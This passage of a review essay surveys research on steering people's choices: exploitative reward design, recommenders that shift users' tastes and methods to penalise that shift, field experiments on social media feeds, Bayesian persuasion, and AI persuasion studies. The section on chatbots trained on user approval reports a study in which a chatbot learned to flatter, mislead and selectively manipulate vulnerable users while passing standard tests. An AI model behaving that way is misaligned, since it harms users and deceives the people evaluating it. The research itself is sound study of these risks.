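An honest alternative often works better. Akagi and Kurashima also study a designer who divides the reward among several shorter tasks and must set reachable goals. In the 100-step case, the best such plan under their formulas pays 0.01 after every step and produces 4.47 of progress for the same total reward of 1. That is more than twice the progress the unreachable goal produces, so the case for exploitation holds only if the designer cannot divide the reward or does not want to pay it. Dividing the reward does not increase everyone's progress. In the three-day task with β = 0.5, daily payments produce 1.22 of progress, while a single payment produces 1.33.

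The advantage of exploitative rewards may also be an artifact of the model. Akagi and Kurashima compare their results with an earlier model by Akagi, Kim and Kurashima, in which time is continuous and people discount hyperbolically. In that model, reachable goals always produce more progress than unreachable ones, and dividing the reward finely is always best. Akagi and Kurashima do not know exactly why the models' results differ, and they call for experiments to test which model describes people better.

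Exploitative rewards also raise three ethical worries. They work only if people fail, so repeated use may undermine people's confidence in their abilities. People may also stop trusting the designer and become reluctant to work at all. Because the designer gains most from people with a strong present bias, those people may suffer disproportionate losses.

### Making the far-sighted choice pay now

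Another approach is to pay the person for each step toward a target. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) models someone who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, including any payment offered. The designer looks for the cheapest sequence of payments that leads the person to the target. For example, a retailer might offer a series of discounts to get a customer to buy a whole group of products.

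If the designer knows what the person wants, a computer can efficiently find the cheapest sequence of offers. If the person could be any of several types and the offers can adapt to past responses, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist. The problem becomes easy again if one type always demands a higher payment than the others, because the designer can then plan for that type alone.

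Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, study a designer with a limited budget and a person who is short-sighted or discounts hyperbolically. The designer can change the rewards before the person starts, or offer a bonus at the moment of choice. Yu and Ho call the bonus an "action nudge", though it alters incentives. The bonus must be large enough to make the designer's preferred action look as good to the person as the one they would otherwise choose. Yu and Ho prove that a designer who wrongly assumes the person is rational can get almost none of the benefit that the right model would have brought.

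The experiment tested both methods on 300 paid online workers, who moved around a 10 × 10 grid to collect points and could see rewards only one, two or three squares away. Changing the rewards used 73.7 points and raised the total by 142.9, while bonuses used 50.3 points and raised it by 119.2. The model of a short-sighted person predicted 54% of moves under changed rewards and 69% under bonuses, compared with 37% and 46% for the model of a rational person. The experiment created short-sightedness by hiding information, so it shows that people respond to well-placed rewards when they cannot see far. It is weaker evidence about people who can see future rewards but discount them.

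In that experiment, the designer and the workers wanted the same thing. Yu and Ho also simulated people whose rewards were unrelated to the designer's or directly opposed to them. The same algorithms still steered these people, but generally needed a larger budget. To protect people in such cases, Yu and Ho suggest limiting the changes a designer may make.

Falk Lieder's group uses a similar method to help people reach their own goals. The method awards points in proportion to how much an action improves a person's prospects and deducts points for actions that worsen them, so even someone who cared only about the next moment would choose what is best in the long run. Four experiments in *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) suggest that it helps people decide better and faster, procrastinate less and finish work on time.

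*Gamification of Behavior Change* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the habit of drinking water before meals. Habit strength is rated from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, each success closes a tenth of the gap to 1, and each failure removes a tenth of the current strength. Drinking the water takes effort equal to the gap, so it gets easier as the habit grows. With a maximum of 13 points, a person whose habit strength is 0.6 gains 5 points for drinking the water and loses about 8 for forgetting. As the habit strengthens, the bonus shrinks and the penalty grows, but acting always earns about 13 points more than not acting.

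In a 40-day trial, 43 people used a chatbot with these points, 48 used it without them, and 51 received neither feedback nor reminders. The first group drank the water 14.7 times on average, compared with 11.6 times in each of the other two groups. Afterwards, all three groups drank it equally often, and their habits had strengthened by similar amounts. The points changed behaviour while they were offered, but there was no sign that they changed the people in a lasting way.

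### Steering choices when both options pay the same

Some designers influence choices without making the option they favour any better. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to do this. Each participant chose between two options 100 times, and each option carried a small reward in exactly 25 rounds. Competitors chose those rounds to make participants pick one particular option as often as possible. They could submit a fixed schedule or a program that reacted to each participant's choices.

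Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning would steer choices better than psychological rules of thumb. One simple rule is to put the favoured option's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. In simulations, this led an artificial learner to choose the favoured option 55% of the time. A schedule designed with an exact model of that learner reached 64%, and one designed with the wrong model reached 53%.

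The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that quantitative models were the most successful approach. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their entry, which reacted to participants' choices and was based on a psychological idea, outperformed all the others. Participants chose the option it favoured 69.8% of the time, about five percentage points more than under the best fixed schedule. Both conclusions can be true if the first is only about fixed schedules.

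The algorithm built by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues exploits people's attraction to patterns. At first it rewards every second choice of the favoured option, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return. The algorithm places most of the other option's rewards in rounds when a participant committed to the favoured option is unlikely to find them, or leaves them until the end. The other option looks poor to anyone who tries it, although it carries as many rewards.

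Participants who faced the winning algorithm earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random, while those who faced the other algorithms averaged more than 28. The few who divided their choices fairly evenly against the winning algorithm earned 28. All the participants were trying to earn as much as they could, so the bias worked against their aim.

An AI can also learn to find such weaknesses even if its designer has no theory of them. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained neural networks to imitate people's choices, then used the networks to develop an artificial opponent. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, describes three experiments in which people played games against the computer. The games involved choosing between actions, holding back a response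 and making social decisions. In each experiment, the opponent steered people towards the behaviour it was trained to produce. CSIRO adds that the same framework can build trust. In *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) simulated police patrols that exploited criminals' misjudgement of odds, so that the criminals gained less from crime than they expected.

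### When does relying on a bias serve the person?

The person in the earlier example has reached 0.65 of a goal of 1.4 and is about to quit on the last day. A parameter-changing planner could get them to finish by raising their β from 0.5 to just above 0.56 for that day. A designer who leaves β alone could get the same result by raising the reward from 1 to 1.12. A designer who wanted the progress without paying the reward would change nothing and let the person quit.

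The two approaches differ clearly on discounting but much less clearly on burden. In Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, the badge or cash that lowers burden works as an extra reward, as Yu and Ho's bonuses do. An app that pays a patient two dollars per session fits both approaches, and the patient may remain as short-sighted as before.

A more useful test is whether the designer would lose anything if the bias disappeared. Lieder and colleagues' points would become unnecessary, and the user would still form the healthy habit. An honest goal-setter would gain, since a less biased person (one with a higher β) can finish larger goals for the same reward. But a designer who uses exploitative rewards depends on the bias, and so has a reason to look for people who have it and to avoid helping them overcome it.

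The exploitative design also depends on the person's ignorance of how they will feel later. If the person in the three-day task foresaw how they would feel on the last day, they would do 0.41 on the second day instead of 0.37, which would leave just little enough effort for them to finish. With the same β of 0.5, a person with this foresight could complete any goal up to about 1.56, including the 1.53 that was the designer's best trap, and the designer would then have to pay. Akagi and Kurashima's formulas assume a naive person throughout, so a warning could protect people in a way the model does not represent. Dividing the reward honestly works without this ignorance, because each payment is worth the effort at the time the person makes that effort.

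Honest payment does not guarantee that the person benefits. Suppose the designer splits the goal of 1.4 into three equal parts and pays 0.22 on the spot for each. The person accepts on all three days, because 0.22 slightly outweighs each day's effort, and reaches 1.4. The designer has paid 0.66 for about 0.65 of effort, so the person gains almost nothing beyond the progress itself. That is a good bargain for a patient whose progress is a healed shoulder, but if the progress is content for someone else's website, nearly all the gain goes to the designer.

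*How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) studies this second kind of case. In its example, Alice would never complete a task that matters to Bob if she followed her own present-biased plans. Arranging her options so that she completes it uses the same bias as Lieder and colleagues' points do. But if the task matters only to Bob, removing Alice's bias might help her see that she has no reason to do it.

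## How does this differ from recommendation?

Bob arranged Alice's options so that she would finish one particular task. A recommender also arranges a person's options, but it usually has no particular task for them to finish, because its reward comes from whatever they engage with. It ranks items by predicted engagement, as X's feed does. The platform then uses the person's clicks, watch time or ratings to measure success and improve the next predictions.

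Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write a person's engagement with an item as uᵀx. Here u is a list of numbers describing the person's preferences, x is a matching list describing the item, and uᵀx is the result of multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. For example, someone with a preference of 0.8 for comedy and 0.2 for science fiction has an engagement of 0.8 with a pure comedy and 0.5 with a film that is half of each.

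When all the items on offer are equally common, the person picks each with a probability proportional to e^(β·uᵀx). Here β measures how reliably people pick what they like best, and is unrelated to present bias. If one item is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 4.

In the simplest recommender, u is only an input, and the system has no equation for how it might change.

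### How changing a taste can pay

Suppose a video app shows a viewer one clip a day, about either cooking or politics. At first, the viewer watches 60% of cooking clips and 40% of political ones. Each political clip the app shows raises the chance that they watch the next political clip by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. The chance that they watch a cooking clip stays at 60%.

A recommender that maximises only the current day's views shows cooking every day and collects 6 views in ten days on average. A feed that shows only politics collects 0.4 views on the first day, 0.5 on the second and 0.9 from the sixth day on, for a total of 7.5. Its running total is lower than the cooking feed's for four days, equal on the fifth and higher after that. An algorithm that maximises views over the full ten days will therefore choose politics.

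The algorithm has two actions, showing a cooking clip and showing a political clip, just like an ordinary recommender. It has no action called "increase interest in politics", and it doesn't need to represent the viewer's tastes. Training by trial and error only has to detect that feeds that began with political clips had more views by the tenth day. The strategy works because the clips change the viewer, although the program contains no representation of that change.

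Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes bring in more engagement than others. The platform may have more content for them, or a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one. They add that even a recommender that considers only the next click can shift people's tastes as a side effect.

The usual measures of success would not reveal the change. By the tenth day the viewer watches 90% of the political clips and would answer a satisfaction survey according to their new tastes. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. The two feeds look different when judged by the viewer's tastes on the first day, by which ten political clips are worth 4 views and ten cooking clips are worth 6.

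### Measuring and penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues built this kind of comparison into a method that a designer could use before releasing a recommender. Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so they tested it on simulated users whose preferences they knew.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were each represented by an angle, all starting near 130°. At each step, a user picked an item from a selection and then moved towards more convenient preferences. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. A user gains by coming to like the kind of item the feed seems likely to keep offering, but gives up some enjoyment by their present standards. The simulation also made users more predictable in some regions of preference than in others. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable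 users, so it could increase engagement by moving people into those regions.

A real platform would not know how its users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten steps long. The histories contained only the data a platform would record, which are the items on offer and the user's choices. The network estimated the preferences that would best explain each next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, it simulated a choice, added it to the history and repeated these steps. The method assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices, and they acknowledge that this will be hard to specify in practice.

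They then judged shifts against two baselines. The first was the user's initial preferences, and the second was how those preferences would have changed under a recommender that picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, the second baseline would describe someone who could survey all the content and decide freely how to develop. A random feed is a practical substitute that at least removes the recommender's aims.

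The penalised recommender maximises

engagement under current preferences + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences,

where all three terms score the same items, the ones the user actually picked. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1 in the experiments. In the video example, the political feed scores 7.5 by the viewer's current tastes and 4 by their initial tastes. It scores about 6.2 by the tastes they would have had under a random feed, which would also have shown some politics. That makes 17.7 in total. The cooking feed scores 6 on every count, or 18, so the penalised recommender prefers it.

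Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and judged them with full knowledge of those users' preferences. They call this oracle training and evaluation, and the table shows the scores. A myopic recommender considers only the next step.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
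|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one small region. Judged by their initial preferences, what users chose there had slightly negative value. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but some of that gain is built in, because the penalised recommender maximises that sum. The fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

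The method also worked when the recommenders trained on the neural network's imitation of the users. Judged by the users' true preferences, the sum was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network estimated 7.17 and 15.15. It ranked the two recommenders correctly but scored the harmful one at more than twice its true value. A designer could therefore use such a model to choose between recommenders, but should be wary of using it to certify that one is safe.

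Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The baselines are also deliberately cautious. If a viewer discovers a lasting love of opera through a recommender, their preferences have moved away from both baselines, and the penalty applies as it would to a harmful change.

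### Recommenders with a destination

Some researchers build recommenders that change tastes on purpose. *Influential Recommender System* (2022) defines the task as leading a user towards a chosen item through an "influence path", a series of recommendations that starts from the user's current interests. Later work calls this proactive recommendation. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs listeners for it. Users tend to ignore unfamiliar items, so the system approaches the target gradually. To bring a science fiction fan to a comedy, it might suggest *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*.

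ProRL's reward has three parts. Two reward the shift toward the target: the rise in the predicted probability that the user will accept it, and the rise in its rank among all items. The third, the average probability that the user accepts each item along the way, keeps the user from losing patience. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) instead uses a language model to write the path. The model's instructions forbid recommending the target directly and require each item to be closely related to the next.

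Hou and colleagues found that standard training soon gave nearly every user the same path, at the maximum length of ten items. Each extra item added a little reward on average, so the system learned to extend the path before it learned which items to pick. They corrected this by subtracting the average gain per step, and on one film data set the paths settled at about four items. In Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, by contrast, every intervention carries a penalty, which gives the planner an incentive to intervene less.

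On that film data set, ProRL's paths multiplied the predicted probability of accepting the target by about 17, compared with about 12 for the best earlier method. On a video game data set, the factor was about 3. But these predictions come from a simulated user, a recommender model trained on past behaviour. When Hou and colleagues evaluated the same paths with a different model, the factor fell to about 12 for films and about 1.2 for games.

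A larger problem is that the simulation cannot distinguish changing a taste from discovering one. It adds every item on the path to the person's history, as if they had accepted them all, and then predicts their next choice. Three comedies in the history will raise the predicted likelihood of choosing a fourth, whether they created a liking for comedy or revealed an existing one. To distinguish the two, an experiment with real people would need a comparison group and a measure of interest taken outside the feed.

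Proactive recommenders come close to parameter-changing planners because they plan several steps ahead with a model of the person and have a specified target. However, they try to change only what the person wants, not discounting or burden. The choice of target also differs, since the physical therapy planner works towards a goal the patient has stated, while in ProRL the platform picks the item. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) notes that most earlier work does not clearly explain how targets are chosen, and it sets its own to treat items more fairly. Like the jazz catalogue, fairness among items is not a reason that comes from the listener.

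### Feeds and attitudes in the field

In simulations, people change because the researchers wrote a rule that makes them change. Formal models have the same limit. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a mechanism by which personalised ranking for engagement can polarise an audience, but experiments are needed to measure how strong such effects are. Most of these experiments measure political attitudes, which mix what people want with what they believe.

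Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active US users of X in 2023 to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using it did not significantly change their views. The paper offers this difference as an explanation for the Facebook and Instagram results, since those experiments switched the algorithm off. Neither switch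 affected partisanship or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party).

The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The algorithm had changed whom they chose to follow, and those choices continued to affect what they saw in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had opted for the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the study did not measure.

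If switching a recommender off does not undo its influence, a designer who uses today's users as the baseline will miss any changes the recommender has already caused in them. Carroll and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed estimating how each user would have developed under a different recommender from their first day on the platform.

Other experiments changed which posts people saw within an algorithmic feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied 1,256 users of X for ten days, with altered feeds for the last seven. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes lower in the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Adding such posts cooled those feelings by 2.48 degrees. Both estimates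 are imprecise, and their confidence intervals only just exclude zero.

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Their 9,386 participants included a control group. For the others, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The rankings together reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Two rankings had a significant effect individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and the other added news from credible outlets. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy across party lines or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the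 platforms. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, so the effect of changing the ranking on all devices may be larger.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, detected no such change in attitudes. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of them, some participants got recommendations mostly from the same political side as the last video they watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations did change what people watched and for how long. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

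Surveys of individuals can also miss an effect on the group. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed makes political debate less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow. This can happen without anyone's opinions changing.

These experiments show that a feed can shift attitudes a little, and that some shifts outlast it. They do not show that an algorithm learned to cause a shift because it increased engagement. The evidence on whether such shifts increase engagement, as the taste for politics did in the video example, is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement in either direction. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the less polarising rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by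 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. On X, at least, a recommender that maximised time on the site would not have avoided the less polarising rankings.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has the same kind of objective as a recommender. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly collected conversations between a chatbot and simulated users, and the users' positive or negative ratings, then retrained the chatbot to earn better ratings. They note that developers already train recommenders in similar ways.

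The chatbot started out well-behaved but within a few rounds learned to flatter, mislead or encourage users whenever that improved its ratings. In one setting, its advice affected what users did next, and their experience of doing it affected their later ratings. The chatbot learned to push people towards harmful choices that felt good at first. As in the video example, the reward depended only on users' responses, and training improved those responses by influencing the users.

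When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot also learned to identify and influence them using cues in their background information, while behaving properly with everyone else. Such a change would barely show in an average over all users. The retrained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

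Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic. The study shows what a model can learn in training when some users reward bad behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many real people reward it.

### Declared actions and unmodelled routes

The physical therapy app and the video app can both leave a person with different wants or different patience, but only the therapy app's log would record the change as an action. It would show, for example, that on Tuesday the app raised the patient's discount factor, at a cost of 1. A clinician could count these actions, limit them, raise their cost or remove the option altogether. The video app's log would show only that it played a political clip, whether the clip suited an existing taste or helped to create one. To tell which, someone would have to estimate how the viewer's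 tastes would otherwise have changed, as Carroll and colleagues did, or run an experiment like Gauthier and colleagues'.

The difference therefore lies in how a system is specified, not in what kind of product it is. Carroll and colleagues' penalty gives a recommender an explicit term for the preference shift it causes. A proactive recommender has an explicit target and measures its progress toward it, though each step is an ordinary recommendation.

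Whether a change is declared does not determine whether it is good. A platform can openly steer listeners towards jazz because it owns the catalogue, and a viewer may be glad of an interest that no one planned. The penalty for a declared action can also leave out the person's interests. In Nofshin and colleagues' simulations, a penalty of 1 discourages unnecessary interventions, but no term covers what a patient loses if their original discount factor was right for their circumstances.

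A parameter-changing planner, too, can affect a person in ways its designer did not model, because the label on an action covers only the intended effect. Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning models an encouraging message as reducing the burden for one step. If such messages also made a patient less willing to exercise without them, the log would still record only a series of small reductions in burden.

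## How does this differ from persuasion?

Kamenica and Gentzkow use "persuasion" for anything that changes beliefs. A message from a therapy app is persuasion in this sense if it tells the patient something they did not know, but not if it only makes a session feel easier. In their model, the person has two guarantees, and loses both once an AI can change the person's discount factor or rewards.

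### The prosecutor and the judge

In the model, a sender and a receiver start with the same belief about some fact. The sender chooses a signal, which is a rule that sets the probability of each message given the truth about that fact. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She then takes the action she prefers given her new belief, and her preferences never change. The sender cannot falsify or hide the resulting message, or alter the receiver's payoffs.

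The standard example of persuasion is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% if an investigation always finds the truth.

The prosecutor can do better by choosing which tests to order and which questions to ask. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The probability of guilt after such a result is 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She does this although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce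 convictions. If the investigation pointed to guilt for one more innocent defendant, the probability would fall below 0.5 and she would convict no one.

### Two guarantees

The first guarantee is that the receiver's average belief after the message equals her belief before it. The probability of each message, multiplied by the probability of guilt given that message, is the probability that both occur. Adding these up over all the messages gives the overall probability of guilt:

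P(message 1) × P(guilty | message 1) + P(message 2) × P(guilty | message 2) = P(guilty).

In the example, the judge's average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can raise the judge's belief in some cases only by lowering it in others. Since the judge needs a belief of at least 0.5 to convict and the average must stay at 0.3, she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases.

The second guarantee is that the message does not make the receiver worse off on average. She could always ignore it and take her default action, which for the judge is to acquit. After each message she takes the action that is best given that message, so

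average value of the best action after each message ≥ average value of the default action after each message = value of the default action with no message.

Acquitting everyone would make the judge right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is right in 30 convictions and 40 acquittals out of 100 cases, which is also 70%, so the investigation leaves her no better or worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in sales, where the product trial that is best for the firm leaves buyers only just willing to buy, and the firm captures all the surplus.

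The second guarantee protects only the receiver, and 30 innocent defendants go to prison in the example. It also holds only when the receiver's payoff doesn't depend on what other receivers do. Kamenica describes a case where all drivers could get home sooner if a routing service gave them partial rather than full information about traffic.

Both guarantees require the receiver to know the sender's rule. Suppose the prosecutor secretly reported guilt in every case, and the judge believed the reports came from a complete investigation. Her average belief in guilt would rise from 0.3 to 1, but she would be right only 30% of the time. A chatbot with hidden instructions to promote a view puts its users in a similar position.

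### Why a change in preferences breaks both

The person in the earlier example can take a distraction worth 0.25 or pursue a goal worth 1 that is three steps away. Their γ is 0.7, and they believe they have a 0.6 chance of success. They will pursue the goal only if they think the chance is at least 0.25/0.343 = 0.73. Suppose a persuader can arrange a test that gives evidence about whether they would succeed. By the first guarantee, the persuader can get them to pursue the goal at most 0.6/0.73 = 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, the test must show that they would fail.

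An AI that raises a person's γ to 0.8 can get them to pursue the goal every time. The laws of probability don't require a rise in γ on one occasion to be balanced by a fall on another, and the same is true of the reward the person attaches to the goal.

The second guarantee fails because its proof uses the same preferences to choose the action and to score it. If the AI raises γ to 0.8, the person chooses the goal by the new γ. By the old γ, the goal is worth 0.206, which is 0.044 less than the distraction they gave up. By the new γ, it is worth 0.307, which is 0.057 more. People always choose what is best by the preferences they have at the time, so scoring by the new preferences would not protect anyone, even from an AI that made them crave something useless.

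In the persuasion model, the receiver can ignore the message, which protects them. The patient in Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning lacks this protection, because once the AI has raised γ, the patient plans with the new value and cannot go back to the old one.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also exclude cash payments from persuasion, but paying a person differs from changing their preferences. In a single decision, a bonus for one option leaves the other options unchanged, so the person is no worse off by their own fixed preferences. This is not guaranteed when the AI changes how the person values an outcome but not the outcome itself.

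### Many messages

The first guarantee still holds when messages are repeated. A Bayesian's belief before seeing a message equals their expected belief after seeing it. Kamenica notes that letting the prosecutor investigate further after seeing the first result changes nothing, because a single well-designed investigation could include every follow-up. Ten reports therefore cannot raise the conviction rate above 60%.

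The second guarantee is less secure when today's choice affects tomorrow's situation, as it does in an MDP. It still holds for someone who plans ahead with stable preferences, because they could ignore every message, but it can fail for someone who considers only the current step. For example, a short-sighted patient who learns from a truthful message that a good film is on tonight may skip a session and lose progress that was worth more to them. The message changes only a belief, but it causes harm because of how the patient discounts the future.

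### Receivers who underreact

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study people who update too little. If μ₀ is the receiver's initial belief and ν is what Bayes' rule would give after the message, the receiver's actual new belief is

(1 − α) × μ₀ + α × ν.

A receiver with an α of 1 is a perfect Bayesian, and one with an α of 0 ignores the message. In the running example, an online marketplace warns merchants about possible fraud. One merchant may treat a warning as strong evidence while another discounts it.

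If the judge has an α of 0.5, she convicts only on evidence that would raise a Bayesian's belief in guilt to 0.3 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.7. The prosecutor must then order a more accurate investigation, which wrongly points to guilt for only about 13 of every 100 defendants. Her scepticism therefore reduces convictions from 60 to 43 and raises the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 87%. If α is below about 0.29, however, she will not convict even on proof of guilt.

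Pan and colleagues prove that persuasion cannot make such a receiver worse off on average than no persuasion. Since her initial belief favoured the default action, any evidence strong enough to change her mind would have moved a Bayesian further. She therefore changes her action only when the evidence supports it, though she may sometimes fail to change when she should.

The proof does not extend to people who overreact to evidence. Suppose the judge moves twice as far towards guilt as the evidence warrants. A probability of 0.4 feels like 0.5 to her, so the prosecutor can get 75 convictions, 45 of them wrong. The judge is right 55% of the time, less often than if she had acquitted everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the cause.

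A sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly can learn α from her actions. Pan and colleagues show that the sender should begin with stronger evidence than necessary and weaken it in small steps, because slightly too strong evidence still works with only a small loss to the sender, while slightly too weak evidence loses the whole opportunity. Over T rounds, the sender's total loss compared with a sender who knew α from the start grows only in proportion to log log T. A simple binary search gives a bound proportional to log T. For a million rounds, log₂ T is about 20 and log₂ log₂ T is about 4.

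A receiver can gain or lose when the sender knows her bias. In one of their examples, a receiver with an α of 0.2 earns 0.33 if the sender knows her bias and nothing if the sender assumes she is Bayesian. With an α of 1/3, she earns 0.25 if the sender knows her bias and 0.30 if the sender assumes she is Bayesian.

In this model the sender learns α but does not change it. An AI that also raised α, by winning the person's trust, would change one of the person's parameters but not their preferences. If the judge's α rose from 0.5 to 1, she would become a better Bayesian, but the prosecutor would go back to the weaker investigation, and the judge's accuracy would drop from 87% to 70%.

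### What language models have changed

Some experiments with language models measure beliefs about facts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a study in which such beliefs fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months.

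Researchers more often measure attitudes, such as agreement with a policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved their ratings by 12.9 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and ordinary online workers by 4.7.

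The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuading people by giving them information fits the idea of persuasion as changing beliefs, although someone who reads that many claims in 14 minutes can check few of them.

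Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change people's views while they use it for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

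The hidden persuader rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned it. The comparison also makes the open conversation look stronger, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side test, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it, and the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after three weeks. A therapy app would have far more chances to bring up its subject than the hidden persuader did, because its users come to talk about therapy.

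How much a message changes people's attitudes may not predict how much it changes their choices. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. Supplying information changed attitudes, but they found no evidence that it changed behaviour. All eight strategies aimed at behaviour changed it more than the best strategy for changing attitudes did. A model in which messages change actions only by changing beliefs may therefore leave out much of what moves people to act.

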